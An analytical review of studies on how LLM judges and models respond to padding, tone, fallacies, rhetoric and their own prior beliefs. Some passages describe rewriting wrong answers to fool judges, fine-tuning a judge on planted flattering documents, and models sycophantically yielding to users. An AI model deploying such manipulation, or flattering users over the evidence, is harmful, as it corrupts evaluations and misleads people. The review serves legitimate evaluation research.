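The judges in the October study mostly penalised padding, the reverse of the March result, although the two findings sound alike. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in one test and the worse answer in another. The typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97 to 85 per cent when the better answer was padded, and hardly changed when the worse one was. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. Its accuracy rose from 86 to 95 per cent with the better answer padded and fell to 72 per cent with the worse one padded.

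JudgeBiasBench cannot detect a judge's bias against a stylistic feature. Zhou and colleagues had a model add each feature to the answer that people had rejected and remove it from the one they had preferred, so a judge that penalises the feature is pushed towards the right verdict and looks robust. This could be one reason why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong on only 3.1 per cent of the pairs with fake authority, given how strongly later models penalise citations.

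It is debatable whether punishing padding is a bias. The judge's instructions in the October tests say to ignore length, so a verdict that changes when the answer gets longer breaks them. But they also say to choose the more helpful answer, and repeating the price of a magazine three times does not make an answer more helpful. Both answers reach the right result, so the judge has to decide whether a wordy but clear solution is better than a brief, slangy one, and readers could reasonably disagree about that.

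The March audit still found a good deal of the older bias. Edits to length turned 11.2 per cent of correct verdicts wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5 per cent for o4-mini and 66.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the reward models in the audit, the share was 12.5 to 38.2 per cent. In October, padding the worse answer changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges. The judges in the March audit were older, which probably explains some of this difference, but the texts differed too.

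### Close calls and random flips

An edit is more likely to change a verdict if the two answers were already close in quality. The pairs in JudgeBiasBench come from human preference data, where the better answer may be only slightly better. But each of the 500 pairs in the October length tests has one clear answer and one deliberately unclear one. Ye and colleagues noticed in 2024 that edits mattered more in preference data, and suggested the same explanation.

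Lukassen and colleagues could test this because they mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. In most of the tests, 30 per cent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed after the edit, compared with 3 per cent of those given with more than 0.9. We would expect roughly this pattern from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores, and 0.9 to a gap of about 2.2. If padding takes 1 point from the leading answer, its chance of winning falls from 60 to 36 per cent in the close pair, which changes the verdict, but only from 90 to 77 per cent in the clear pair, which does not. The percentage of changed verdicts therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge, so the same judge can look robust on one set of pairs and fragile on another.

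Some verdicts change for no reason at all. A judge that gives a different verdict each time it sees a close pair will seem biased in any test that just counts changes. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again:

excess = share changed after the edit − share changed on a plain repeat

Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change on a repeat can make a considerable difference to the measured effect of answer order. When the two answers swapped places, about 14 per cent of verdicts changed for Clef, a typed decision model, and about 15 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, the language model it is built on. Clef never changed a verdict on a repeat, but Qwen did in about 9 per cent of cases, so the excess over repeats was 14 percentage points for Clef and 6 for Qwen.

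The excess can understate an edit's effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the edit caused. Suppose the edit alone would change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance alone would change 10. Chance reverses 2 of the 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so we see 18 + 8 = 26 changes. Subtracting 10 leaves an excess of 16, when the true effect was 20. The error is small for judges that rarely contradict themselves.

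Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the unedited prompts, but they counted changes in both directions. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Chance alone would make the two counts about equal, since the order of two identical runs makes no difference. The difference of 93 lowered accuracy from 83.9 to 81.8 per cent. The audit's headline figure for this judge, 10.2 per cent of correct verdicts lost, counts only the changes from right to wrong. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a difference far too large to be chance.

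The net figures may be too low, though, because the researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict still matched the human preference. This filter removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. In some of those, the rewrite had presumably damaged the better answer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padded answers in the April audit, so the filter may also have removed pairs that other judges with the same bias would get wrong.

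Random flips matter less for the April and June measures. Random wins for the longer and shorter versions tend to cancel out, so they make the April scores noisier without pushing them in either direction. Random verdicts pull the June measure, a correlation, towards zero.

The audits also disagree about position bias, the preference for an answer because of where it appears. After subtracting repeats, Lukassen and colleagues found at most 6 changed verdicts in 100 for the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight typed decision models still had the bias, with 8 to 24 changed verdicts in 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost none in the April audit, where the two answers were identical and the judge could call a tie. In June, it compared different answers, and the one in the favoured position won 62.5 per cent of the time. Judges may rely on position only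 when they have to choose between answers that differ but seem about equally good.

### When polish and correctness conflict

Rewording an answer while keeping its content the same can greatly change how often LLM judges prefer it, but this may not show whether polish outweighs support. The largest effect in the October tests came from emotional tone. The typical 2026 LLM judge preferred the clearer of two correct answers in 97 per cent of pairs, but in only 30 per cent after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. An angry tone reduced the preference most and a cheerful tone least.

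Both answers were still correct, so no judge had to choose a wrong answer to avoid an unpleasant one. In the example of the four letters to the council, this is like comparing only versions of the supported letter. The rewrites may also have changed more than tone. One angry solution includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge told to consider helpfulness has some reason to mark that down. Some rewrites tended to change the verdicts of nearly every LLM judge, while others changed almost none, which could mean that some of them made the answer worse.

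The fallacy test used the same collection of questions and gives a hint about how judges weigh style against support. When the clear answer's reasoning became nonsense, the judges that had preferred it almost always switched to the slangy answer. A large enough difference in support therefore outweighs a difference in style. But the nonsense was no longer well written, so this was not a true conflict pair.

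LLMBar, a test set from Zeng and colleagues, comes closer to setting polish against correctness. In its pairs, the response that ignores the instruction often has the more polished tone. *Judging the Judges* used 200 of these pairs with the same five judges that had compared markdown with plain prose and short answers with padded ones.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding | Correct on LLMBar (per cent) |
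|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.5 |

Of the five judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown the most and padding nearly the most, yet it scored highest on the conflict pairs, where the more attractive response was often the wrong one. GPT-4o showed almost no preference for either feature and scored about ten points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably identified more reliably which response followed the instruction and gave that more weight than presentation. Five judges are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that we cannot rank judges on conflict pairs by how strongly they favour polish.

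The errors on LLMBar, between a sixth and a third of the pairs, are not all cases of polish winning. The audit counted a tie as an error, and a judge may also misread the instruction. (Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning raised some of the scores.)

JudgeBench, a test set by Tan and colleagues, has an even firmer standard. It contains 350 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues found much larger differences between judges here than on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences:

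| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o agree with people about equally well on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, however, Claude Opus 4.6 chooses the correct answer about 96 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Similar agreement with human preferences can therefore hide a large difference in accuracy between judges.

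A low score on JudgeBench does not show that polish misled the judge, because the wrong answer is not necessarily the better written one. GPT-4o may have been unable to solve many of the problems. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction, so they class fallacy oversight as an error of judgement rather than a bias. Inability and a preference for polish can combine, since a judge that cannot tell which solution is correct has little to go on except how well each is written.

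A more direct test is to add attractive features to the wrong answers. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite wrong answers to exploit possible biases, such as a preference for novelty, while trying to keep the answers wrong. Across seven small open models acting as judges, the average error rate was 6.9 percentage points higher on the rewritten JudgeBench pairs than on the originals. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had made the fewest errors there on the original pairs. In a related result from 2025, persuasive phrases raised the scores that LLM judges gave to wrong mathematical solutions.

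These averages overstate the effect of a typical rewrite. Lai and colleagues kept a candidate bias only if it raised the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, by any amount, and then averaged the error rates for the biases they had kept, so the overall average could only go up. Any rewriting will change some verdicts, and a harmless type of edit would pass this filter about half the time. The weakest judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was wrong on 48.6 per cent of the original pairs, which is close to chance, yet Lai and colleagues counted 48 biases for it, more than for any other model.

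Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder test set, JudgeBench-Pro, which they checked with other models and by hand. Four of the five stronger models they tried did no better on it than guessing. Wrong answers can therefore be deliberately made attractive enough to fool capable judges. But because the test set was built to be difficult, its error rates don't show how often judges are fooled by answers that nobody designed to mislead.

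## Experiments in which a model changes its answer after reading an argument

In these experiments, a model answers a question or takes a position, reads an argument for the other side, and answers again. If models favour fluency over support, forceful or fallacious arguments should persuade them at least as easily as sound ones. A good test needs both kinds, because a model that resists every bad argument might also ignore every good one.

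### Fallacies with and without a right answer

An early study, *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), reported that fallacious arguments wrongly convinced models more often than logical ones did, by 41 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 69 per cent for GPT-4. Its benchmark, LOGICOM, stages debates between two models on 200 claims, such as that declawing cats should be illegal. GPT-3.5, as the persuader, argues for the claim for up to ten rounds, and a third model decides whether the opponent now agrees. In the fallacious version, a helper model rewrites each of the persuader's replies to include a fallacy.

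These headline figures don't match the success rates they are based on. GPT-3.5 accepted 37 per cent of claims in the fallacious debates and 29 per cent in the ordinary ones, which is 28 per cent more. For GPT-4 the rates were 67 and 37 per cent, or 81 per cent more. Both models still accepted more claims in the fallacious debates, and having a helper redraft the arguments does not explain the difference. Payandeh and colleagues also tested a helper that made fair arguments. GPT-4 yielded to the fallacious helper but not the fair one on 28 per cent of claims, and to the fair one but not the fallacious one on 0.8 per cent. For GPT-3.5 the gap was much smaller (17.7 against 10.5 per cent).

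"Wrongly" is harder to define here because the claims come in opposing pairs with no agreed answer, so a model that comes to oppose declawing has not made an error that anyone can check. The logical arguments were only what GPT-3.5 wrote when it was not told to use fallacies, and it did not always pick the most compelling case. The helper that wrote fallacious arguments could also use false information, so GPT-4 may have been persuaded by invented facts that would have been good reasons if true.

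*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark whose questions have a right answer, so a change to a wrong one is clearly a mistake. LoFa contains 19,492 arguments about 1,952 questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, a program collected true facts from the relevant article, and the model DeepSeek-R1 invented false claims to support a wrong answer. Ten models, one for each type of fallacy, combined the facts and false claims into arguments. Another model, which had agreed with a panel of five experts in over 95 per cent of cases, sent back any argument that didn't fit its type.

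One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust, and the correct answer is oxygen. The invented facts are that silicon makes up 55.4 per cent of the crust and that a "Granite Analysis Project" found this. The hasty generalisation is that silicon must dominate the whole crust because it is abundant in granite mountains, lava fields and the sand of the Sahara.

The test has three steps. The model answers the question without any argument, and continues only if it is right. It then reads the false claim on its own, and drops out if it accepts it. Finally it reads up to three fallacious arguments, and answers the question again after each. Its resistance after k arguments is

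LFR@k = questions not answered wrongly after k arguments / questions that reached the arguments

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and rejects the bare false claim on 350 of those. If it has not given the wrong answer on 280 of the 350 after three arguments, LFR@3 is 280 / 350, or 80 per cent. A reply that expresses uncertainty counts as resisting the argument.

The table gives LFR@3 in per cent for four of the six models, averaged over the four sets of questions. (For GPT-4, most of the averages that Shen and colleagues print repeat the results from a single set, so these come from the separate results.)

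| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (a word changes its meaning) | 26 | 29 | 80 | 87 |
| Straw man (distorts the opposing view) | 44 | 57 | 78 | 85 |
| Appeal to authority | 59 | 80 | 67 | 80 |
| False dilemma | 57 | 74 | 84 | 91 |
| Hasty generalisation | 66 | 85 | 88 | 94 |
| False cause | 68 | 86 | 89 | 93 |
| Red herring (changes the subject) | 69 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
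| Slippery slope | 75 | 88 | 91 | 88 |
| Personal attack | 78 | 90 | 86 | 89 |
| Circular reasoning | 77 | 93 | 89 | 93 |
| All ten | 62 | 77 | 84 | 89 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models resist flawed reasoning better than they resist distraction and distortion, a category that includes the straw man, equivocation, the appeal to authority, the personal attack and the red herring. But on most models, personal attacks and red herrings worked no better than a slippery slope. Models are vulnerable to particular fallacies rather than to the whole category, and these differ between model families. Equivocation succeeded on 71 per cent of questions with Llama 3.1 405B and 20 per cent with GPT-4. GPT-4 was least resistant to appeals to authority, at 39 per cent on one set of questions. Instructions to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies on that set by 7 to 13 points,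 but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

Some of the texts contain wording that makes their flaws obvious. The circular argument about oxygen includes a statement that its logic is circular and therefore irrefutable, which may help to explain why models resisted circular reasoning so well. The model that wrote the appeal to authority on the same question left in an opening sentence naming the fallacy.

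A more serious limitation is that LoFa has no sound arguments, so a model that ignored every argument would score 100 per cent. Many of the arguments also contain invented evidence. If a survey really had found that silicon made up 55.4 per cent of the crust, the model would be right to change its answer. Believing the invented figure shows that a model is too trusting, not that it prefers good prose to good reasons. The bare claim in the second step shows that assertion alone was not enough to change these answers, but not whether the change came from the fallacy, the invented facts or the repetition. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier.

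### Force, style and relevance

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested whether a model would choose a forceful argument for a wrong answer over a neutral explanation of the right one. They gave the same model three roles: explaining the right answer neutrally, defending a wrong answer with emotion and no sign of doubt, and judging the two texts. As judge, the model chose the text it considered factually correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and set limits of 30 to 300 words on both texts.

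Their measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, gives more weight to errors that the judge makes confidently. They divide the judge's rating by 5 and multiply it by the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer rather than the other one. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736. Then

override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

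If a judge makes one wrong choice with a confidence of 0.736 and three right ones with a confidence of 0.4 each, the confidence-weighted error rate is 0.736 / (0.736 + 1.2), or 0.38. The unweighted rate is 0.25.

For most of the models, the override rate was lowest when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. At higher limits it rose again for some models, such as Mistral 7B, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out necessary detail, while long ones have more room for emotive rhetoric.

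However, the design cannot show that rhetoric caused the errors, because it always paired a forceful argument for the wrong answer with a calm argument for the right one. A calm argument for the wrong answer might have won just as often. Some errors can also occur without rhetoric. For example, one question asks which Spanish football club with a white and black kit has a name beginning with "Real". The right answer is Real Union, but a small model might well choose Real Madrid whatever the tone, since a judge's own view of a claim can affect its verdict.

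An earlier study that varied style more systematically found little effect. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, contentious questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they gave the model two passages from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to use only those passages. They paired each passage with at least five passages supporting the opposite answer, in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

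Readability and range of vocabulary did not predict a passage's win rate, and perplexity and positive tone had only small effects, which varied between models. The best predictor was the passage's similarity to the question, although this did not hold for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues then had a model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a more objective or technical style had no effect or lowered its win rate. Adding an opening sentence that identified the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially.

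This counts against the idea that models follow whichever text is better written, but it doesn't show that they follow the better evidence. In the definition of cogency, a premise is relevant if it bears on whether the conclusion is true. Relevance was measured here as similarity to the question in topic and wording, which a passage can have without containing any evidence. For example, "Aspartame is linked to cancer, and people who ask whether aspartame is linked to cancer should know this" is very similar to the question but gives no evidence of a link. A table of tumour counts that refers to aspartame only by its additive number could be strong evidence and look much less similar. The sentence about the question adds no support either, so a model that responds to it is relying on a surface feature other than fluency.

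When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing single passages were on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win rates. A model's rating of a text is therefore a poor guide to whether the text will change its answer.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) also found that models favour text that stays close to the topic. It compared models with users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, who post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Chen, Chen and Li collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned a delta and another to the same post that had not. They told eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply had changed their view. The models' verdicts differed from the posters' in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Kappa, which measures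 agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues then estimated which features of a reply were associated with a change of mind. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature persuaded more often when the other features were equal.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
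| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Lists and other formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Assertive wording | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |

People responded to new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. Assertive wording helped slightly with people but had no reliable effect on the models. We would expect the reverse if the models were especially swayed by confidence. The estimated effects of formatting on people and models are almost equal, although Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to it. Only the models' estimate was statistically significant, probably because it pools the verdicts of eight models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42 per cent of posters and on average 24 per cent of models, but only about 1 per cent of replies did so.

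A delta records that an argument persuaded one person, which doesn't mean the argument was sound. In some of the cases where a model disagreed with the poster, the model may have been right to reject a weak argument. Other disagreements may reflect something about the poster that no other reader could know. The dataset doesn't include a second person's verdict, so it can't show how well a human would have done.

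### Legal content and rhetorical form

A decision-maker in court should be open to good arguments but should not simply side with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether language models meet this standard, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with different amounts of reasoning, then decided the cases.

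The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should win about half the time if the quality of its arguments makes no difference. For any two advocates,

persuadability = |wins of A − wins of B| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. Scores can range from 0 to 0.5. For the pair of advocates with the largest difference in success, the judges scored between 0.13 and 0.41, so the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 per cent of trials. GPT-5.1 was generally the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest.

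GPT-5.1 may have made better legal points or presented them better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. GPT-4o with the summary then argued against GPT-4o without it, and won 56 to 68 per cent of trials before four different judges. GPT-5.1 gained less from the summary, winning 51 to 59 per cent. Since the version with the summary won more often in all eight contests, legal content probably had some effect. (The contests are not fully independent, because the judges chose between arguments from the same collection.)

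But giving every advocate the summary barely reduced the differences between them. If better points explained all of GPT-5.1's lead over GPT-4o, supplying both with the same points should have removed much of it. The remaining lead could come from rhetoric or from skill in selecting and developing the points. Their selections did differ, with GPT-4o resting its main argument on the purpose of the law in 66 per cent of its submissions and GPT-5.1 in 36 per cent. GPT-5.1 relied on the wording of the law much more often. Submissions that relied mainly on wording did better, though advocates may turn to purpose when the wording doesn't support their side. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content plays some role, but that they cannot measure how much.

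Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of the arguments. Both preferred GPT-5.1's overall, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last. The models may have been responding to something the graduates did not value. But the graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs (a kappa of 0.12), so their preferences are not a firm standard. The cases also have no right answer, so a judge that follows the stronger advocate has not necessarily decided wrongly.

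### The argument and the conversation around it

A model may change its answer because someone disagrees with it, whatever the argument. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide the cases without arguments, then gave it one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the argument in a fresh prompt, it reached a different verdict from its original one in 11 or 18 per cent of trials, depending on how much reasoning it could do. When the argument came as the user's reply to that verdict, the figures were 55 and 66 per cent. The arguments came from the same source, so most of this difference must come from the conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. However, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 32B changed their verdicts less often in conversation than in a fresh prompt.

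Assigning a role can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with the model as an outside observer, predicting whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight models became more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6 per cent of its verdicts as the poster, but did so in only 8.6 per cent as an observer. Its rejections of successful replies rose from 8.0 to 38.2 per cent, so its total errors hardly changed.

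This is another reason for caution about LOGICOM, where the persuader was instructed to ask in every reply whether the other model was convinced. Both versions of the debate included this pressure, so it cannot by itself explain why fallacies did better, but it may have raised both success rates.

A model can have a low persuadability score and still change its answer often. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest average scores in the legal study, about 0.09. Yet it changed its verdict in 58 per cent of trials when the two sides swapped places, and in 82 per cent when it read an argument for only one side. It seems to have resisted the stronger advocate mainly because it could not tell which advocate was stronger.

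### The right amount of movement

A model may revise its answer in the right direction but by too much. EDB-Bio, a benchmark from October 2026, measures this with real results from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The models then read up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each one stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The correct answer came from the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis, and the models did not see that experiment.

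The weight that a model gives to a result is the change in its log-odds. If its probability goes from p to q,

weight of evidence = ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a result raises a model's probability from 40 to 70 per cent. The odds rise from 0.4 / 0.6 (about 0.67) to 0.7 / 0.3 (about 2.33), which is a factor of 3.5. The weight is the natural logarithm of this factor, ln 3.5, or about 1.25. Igoe and colleagues use decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the same factor, so they would give the weight as about 5.4. Log-odds make it possible to compare changes from different starting points.

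To check whether the models gave results the right weight, the researchers compared the changes in the models' odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the odds of being right rise as much as the model's own odds do. Every model had a slope below 1, which means it overreacted. Qwen3 30B overreacted most, with a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning. If a result moved it from 40 to 70 per cent, it multiplied its odds by 3.5, when on average the result justified multiplying them by only 3.5^0.13, or about 1.18, which would have moved it to 44 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the two most capable models in the test, overreacted less than this. The same Qwen model came closest to 1, at 0.89, after training that rewarded accurate probabilities.

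On average, all the models raised the probability they gave a hypothesis after a supporting result, lowered it after a contrary one and changed it little after an inconclusive one. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would assign the true one a higher probability about 75 per cent of the time. But its probabilities were so poorly scaled that its overall accuracy score was no better than that of a forecaster who always said 50 per cent.

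The models also misjudged how much some results mattered. In the drug experiments, they gave less weight than a ranking by biologists did to results for different drugs that work the same way. Every model except the retrained one gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome, which bear only indirectly on a single gene. EDB-Bio presents its results in a fixed format, so more polished prose cannot explain these errors.

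## Agreement with the conclusion as a rival explanation

When an LLM judge gives the polished letter about speed limits a high mark, the prose may have little to do with it. The model may simply favour lower limits. This prior-belief effect looks just like a preference for fluency whenever the more fluent text also has the conclusion that the judge accepts. (A model's "belief" here means only a position that it takes consistently when asked.)

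### A bare claim and its negation

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with a dataset called ConvinceQA, which contains 27,756 arguments on both sides of 1,263 claims. Of these claims, 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful and 473 are matters of opinion. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7, so the ratings measure effectiveness rather than cogency. One of the four versions of the prompt told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed.

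Some of the arguments are single sentences with no support. A judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. It gave "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6 and praised the sentence for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, although it cites neither. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

That 5-point gap is much larger than the average. For harmful claims, the negated version scored on average 0.78 points higher with Qwen3 4B as the judge, 1.57 with GPT-4o mini, 2.51 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.56 with Aya Expanse 8B. The largest average gap for any model and prompt was 3.4 points, on misinformation. Most of the judges were small open models, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

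A bare assertion could also score 6 or 7 when the model agreed with it, while a well-crafted argument for the other side scored 1 or 2. If polish had the largest effect on the scores, the well-crafted argument should have scored higher.

The instruction to ignore agreement did not remove the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues emphasise that such instructions made the bias worse in 35 to 43 per cent of conditions. In most conditions, however, the instructions reduced the bias or left it unchanged, so they seem more weak than harmful as a remedy.

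The researchers also read the explanations that eight of the models gave for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. Of these explanations, 1 per cent cited specific studies that the text did not mention, and 11 per cent referred vaguely to experts or a scientific consensus. The researchers report that the other 88 per cent noted that evidence was missing. One model called a claim about sexual orientation a "generally accepted truth", acknowledged that it had no supporting evidence, and gave it a 6. The explanations suggest that the models often noticed the lack of support but gave it little weight, though a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the score.

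Low scores are harder to interpret, because they may not reflect disagreement with the conclusion. Gemma 2 9B gave 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property, and 1 to the same statement about white people, with the explanation that the second statement perpetuated racism. The model probably gave the lower score because safety training taught it to treat certain wording as harmful, not because it opposes white people owning property. Safety training may also have affected the score for the sentence recommending bleach, which the judge labelled dangerous as well as unfounded.

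### A person who does not exist

One could defend the judges by arguing that truth might be a reasonable guide to persuasiveness, since an informed reader finds a true sentence, such as "bleach does not cure COVID-19", more convincing than a false one. To test this defence, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and fine-tuned two copies of the open model OLMo 3 7B, one on 1,002 documents that praised him and the other on 836 that criticised him. There are no facts about Anvik, so neither copy can be more accurate than the other, and any difference between their ratings must come from the training.

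The copy trained on praise raised its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and lowered its score for a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. The copy trained on criticism raised its score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. These are the most striking examples, and the average changes reported were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, in the expected directions. The starting scores were also erratic. Before the training, "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" scored 7 and "Soriel Anvik is honest" scored 1, although different prompts may account for that.

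This answers the defence fairly well. One can still say that a judge follows what it takes to be true, since a thousand admiring documents would persuade many people too. But then its rating depends on its training data, and two judges trained on different documents could rate the same argument very differently. A company could exploit this by fine-tuning a judge on documents that flatter the company.

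Familiar wording could also explain the experiment's result. Training repeated the praise 40 times and the criticism 500 times, which must have made the wording familiar as well as the opinions. One could separate the two effects by training a model on documents that repeat "Soriel Anvik is smart" and deny it each time.

Zahraei and colleagues also compared three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it learns from rewards for answers that a program can check. The table shows how much higher the negated claims scored with the first prompt.

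| Stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Verifiable rewards | 2.38 | 3.14 |

The gap was already there after the first stage, grew by 24 to 35 per cent with preference training, and then hardly changed. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training data caused the gap, not the training method, because the gap appears at every stage. I don't think the comparison can show this, since each stage changed both the data and the method. The comparison also starts after pretraining, which may have produced part of the gap.

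### When there is an argument to judge

A judge given a bare claim has almost nothing to assess except the claim itself. Seven of the models therefore also marked well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions, and scored debates in which both speakers used the same structure. The table shows how many more points the acceptable conclusion received than the harmful one for four models.

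| Judge | Bare claims | Essays | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four judges look similar on bare claims, but on essays Gemma took off 3.40 points for a harmful conclusion and Llama only 0.24. Llama and OLMo seem to have relied more on the argument when there was one to assess, so testing only bare claims would overstate their bias on ordinary arguments. But this did not hold under every prompt. When OLMo had to explain its reasoning, its gap in the debates rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

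It may be fair to deduct some marks from an essay defending a stereotype, because its premises are probably not worth believing and a cogent argument needs acceptable premises. But a marker who deducts for that should be able to say which premise is at fault, and should deduct nothing if the task was to mark only the writing.

### Arguments that go against the writer's belief

A debate experiment in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. The researchers asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their positions on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They kept the 145 on which every model's position stayed the same when the question was reworded. GPT-5-chat then compared pairs of arguments on the same question, both written by the same model, one for that model's own position and one against it. It more often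 chose the argument against the writer's position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

This experiment concerns the writer's beliefs, though, while the prior-belief effect depends on those of the judge, GPT-5-chat, which Carro and colleagues did not measure. GPT-5-chat may well have shared many of the writers' positions, since one question is whether a court judge should take a bribe. If so, it often preferred arguments for conclusions it rejected. Carro and colleagues suggest that models, like human liars, may produce more elaborate arguments when they argue against their own beliefs, but they doubt how far the comparison applies.

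The result was reversed when the same models debated each other before another judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They won more often when they defended their own position. In the debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question. On average, 84.5 per cent of them favoured the same side, whichever model was defending it. If the verdicts had been random, the more favoured side would have received about 58 per cent on average. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku's own beliefs played a substantial role, though one side of a question may also just be easier to defend. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, that alone could explain why they did better when they argued sincerely.

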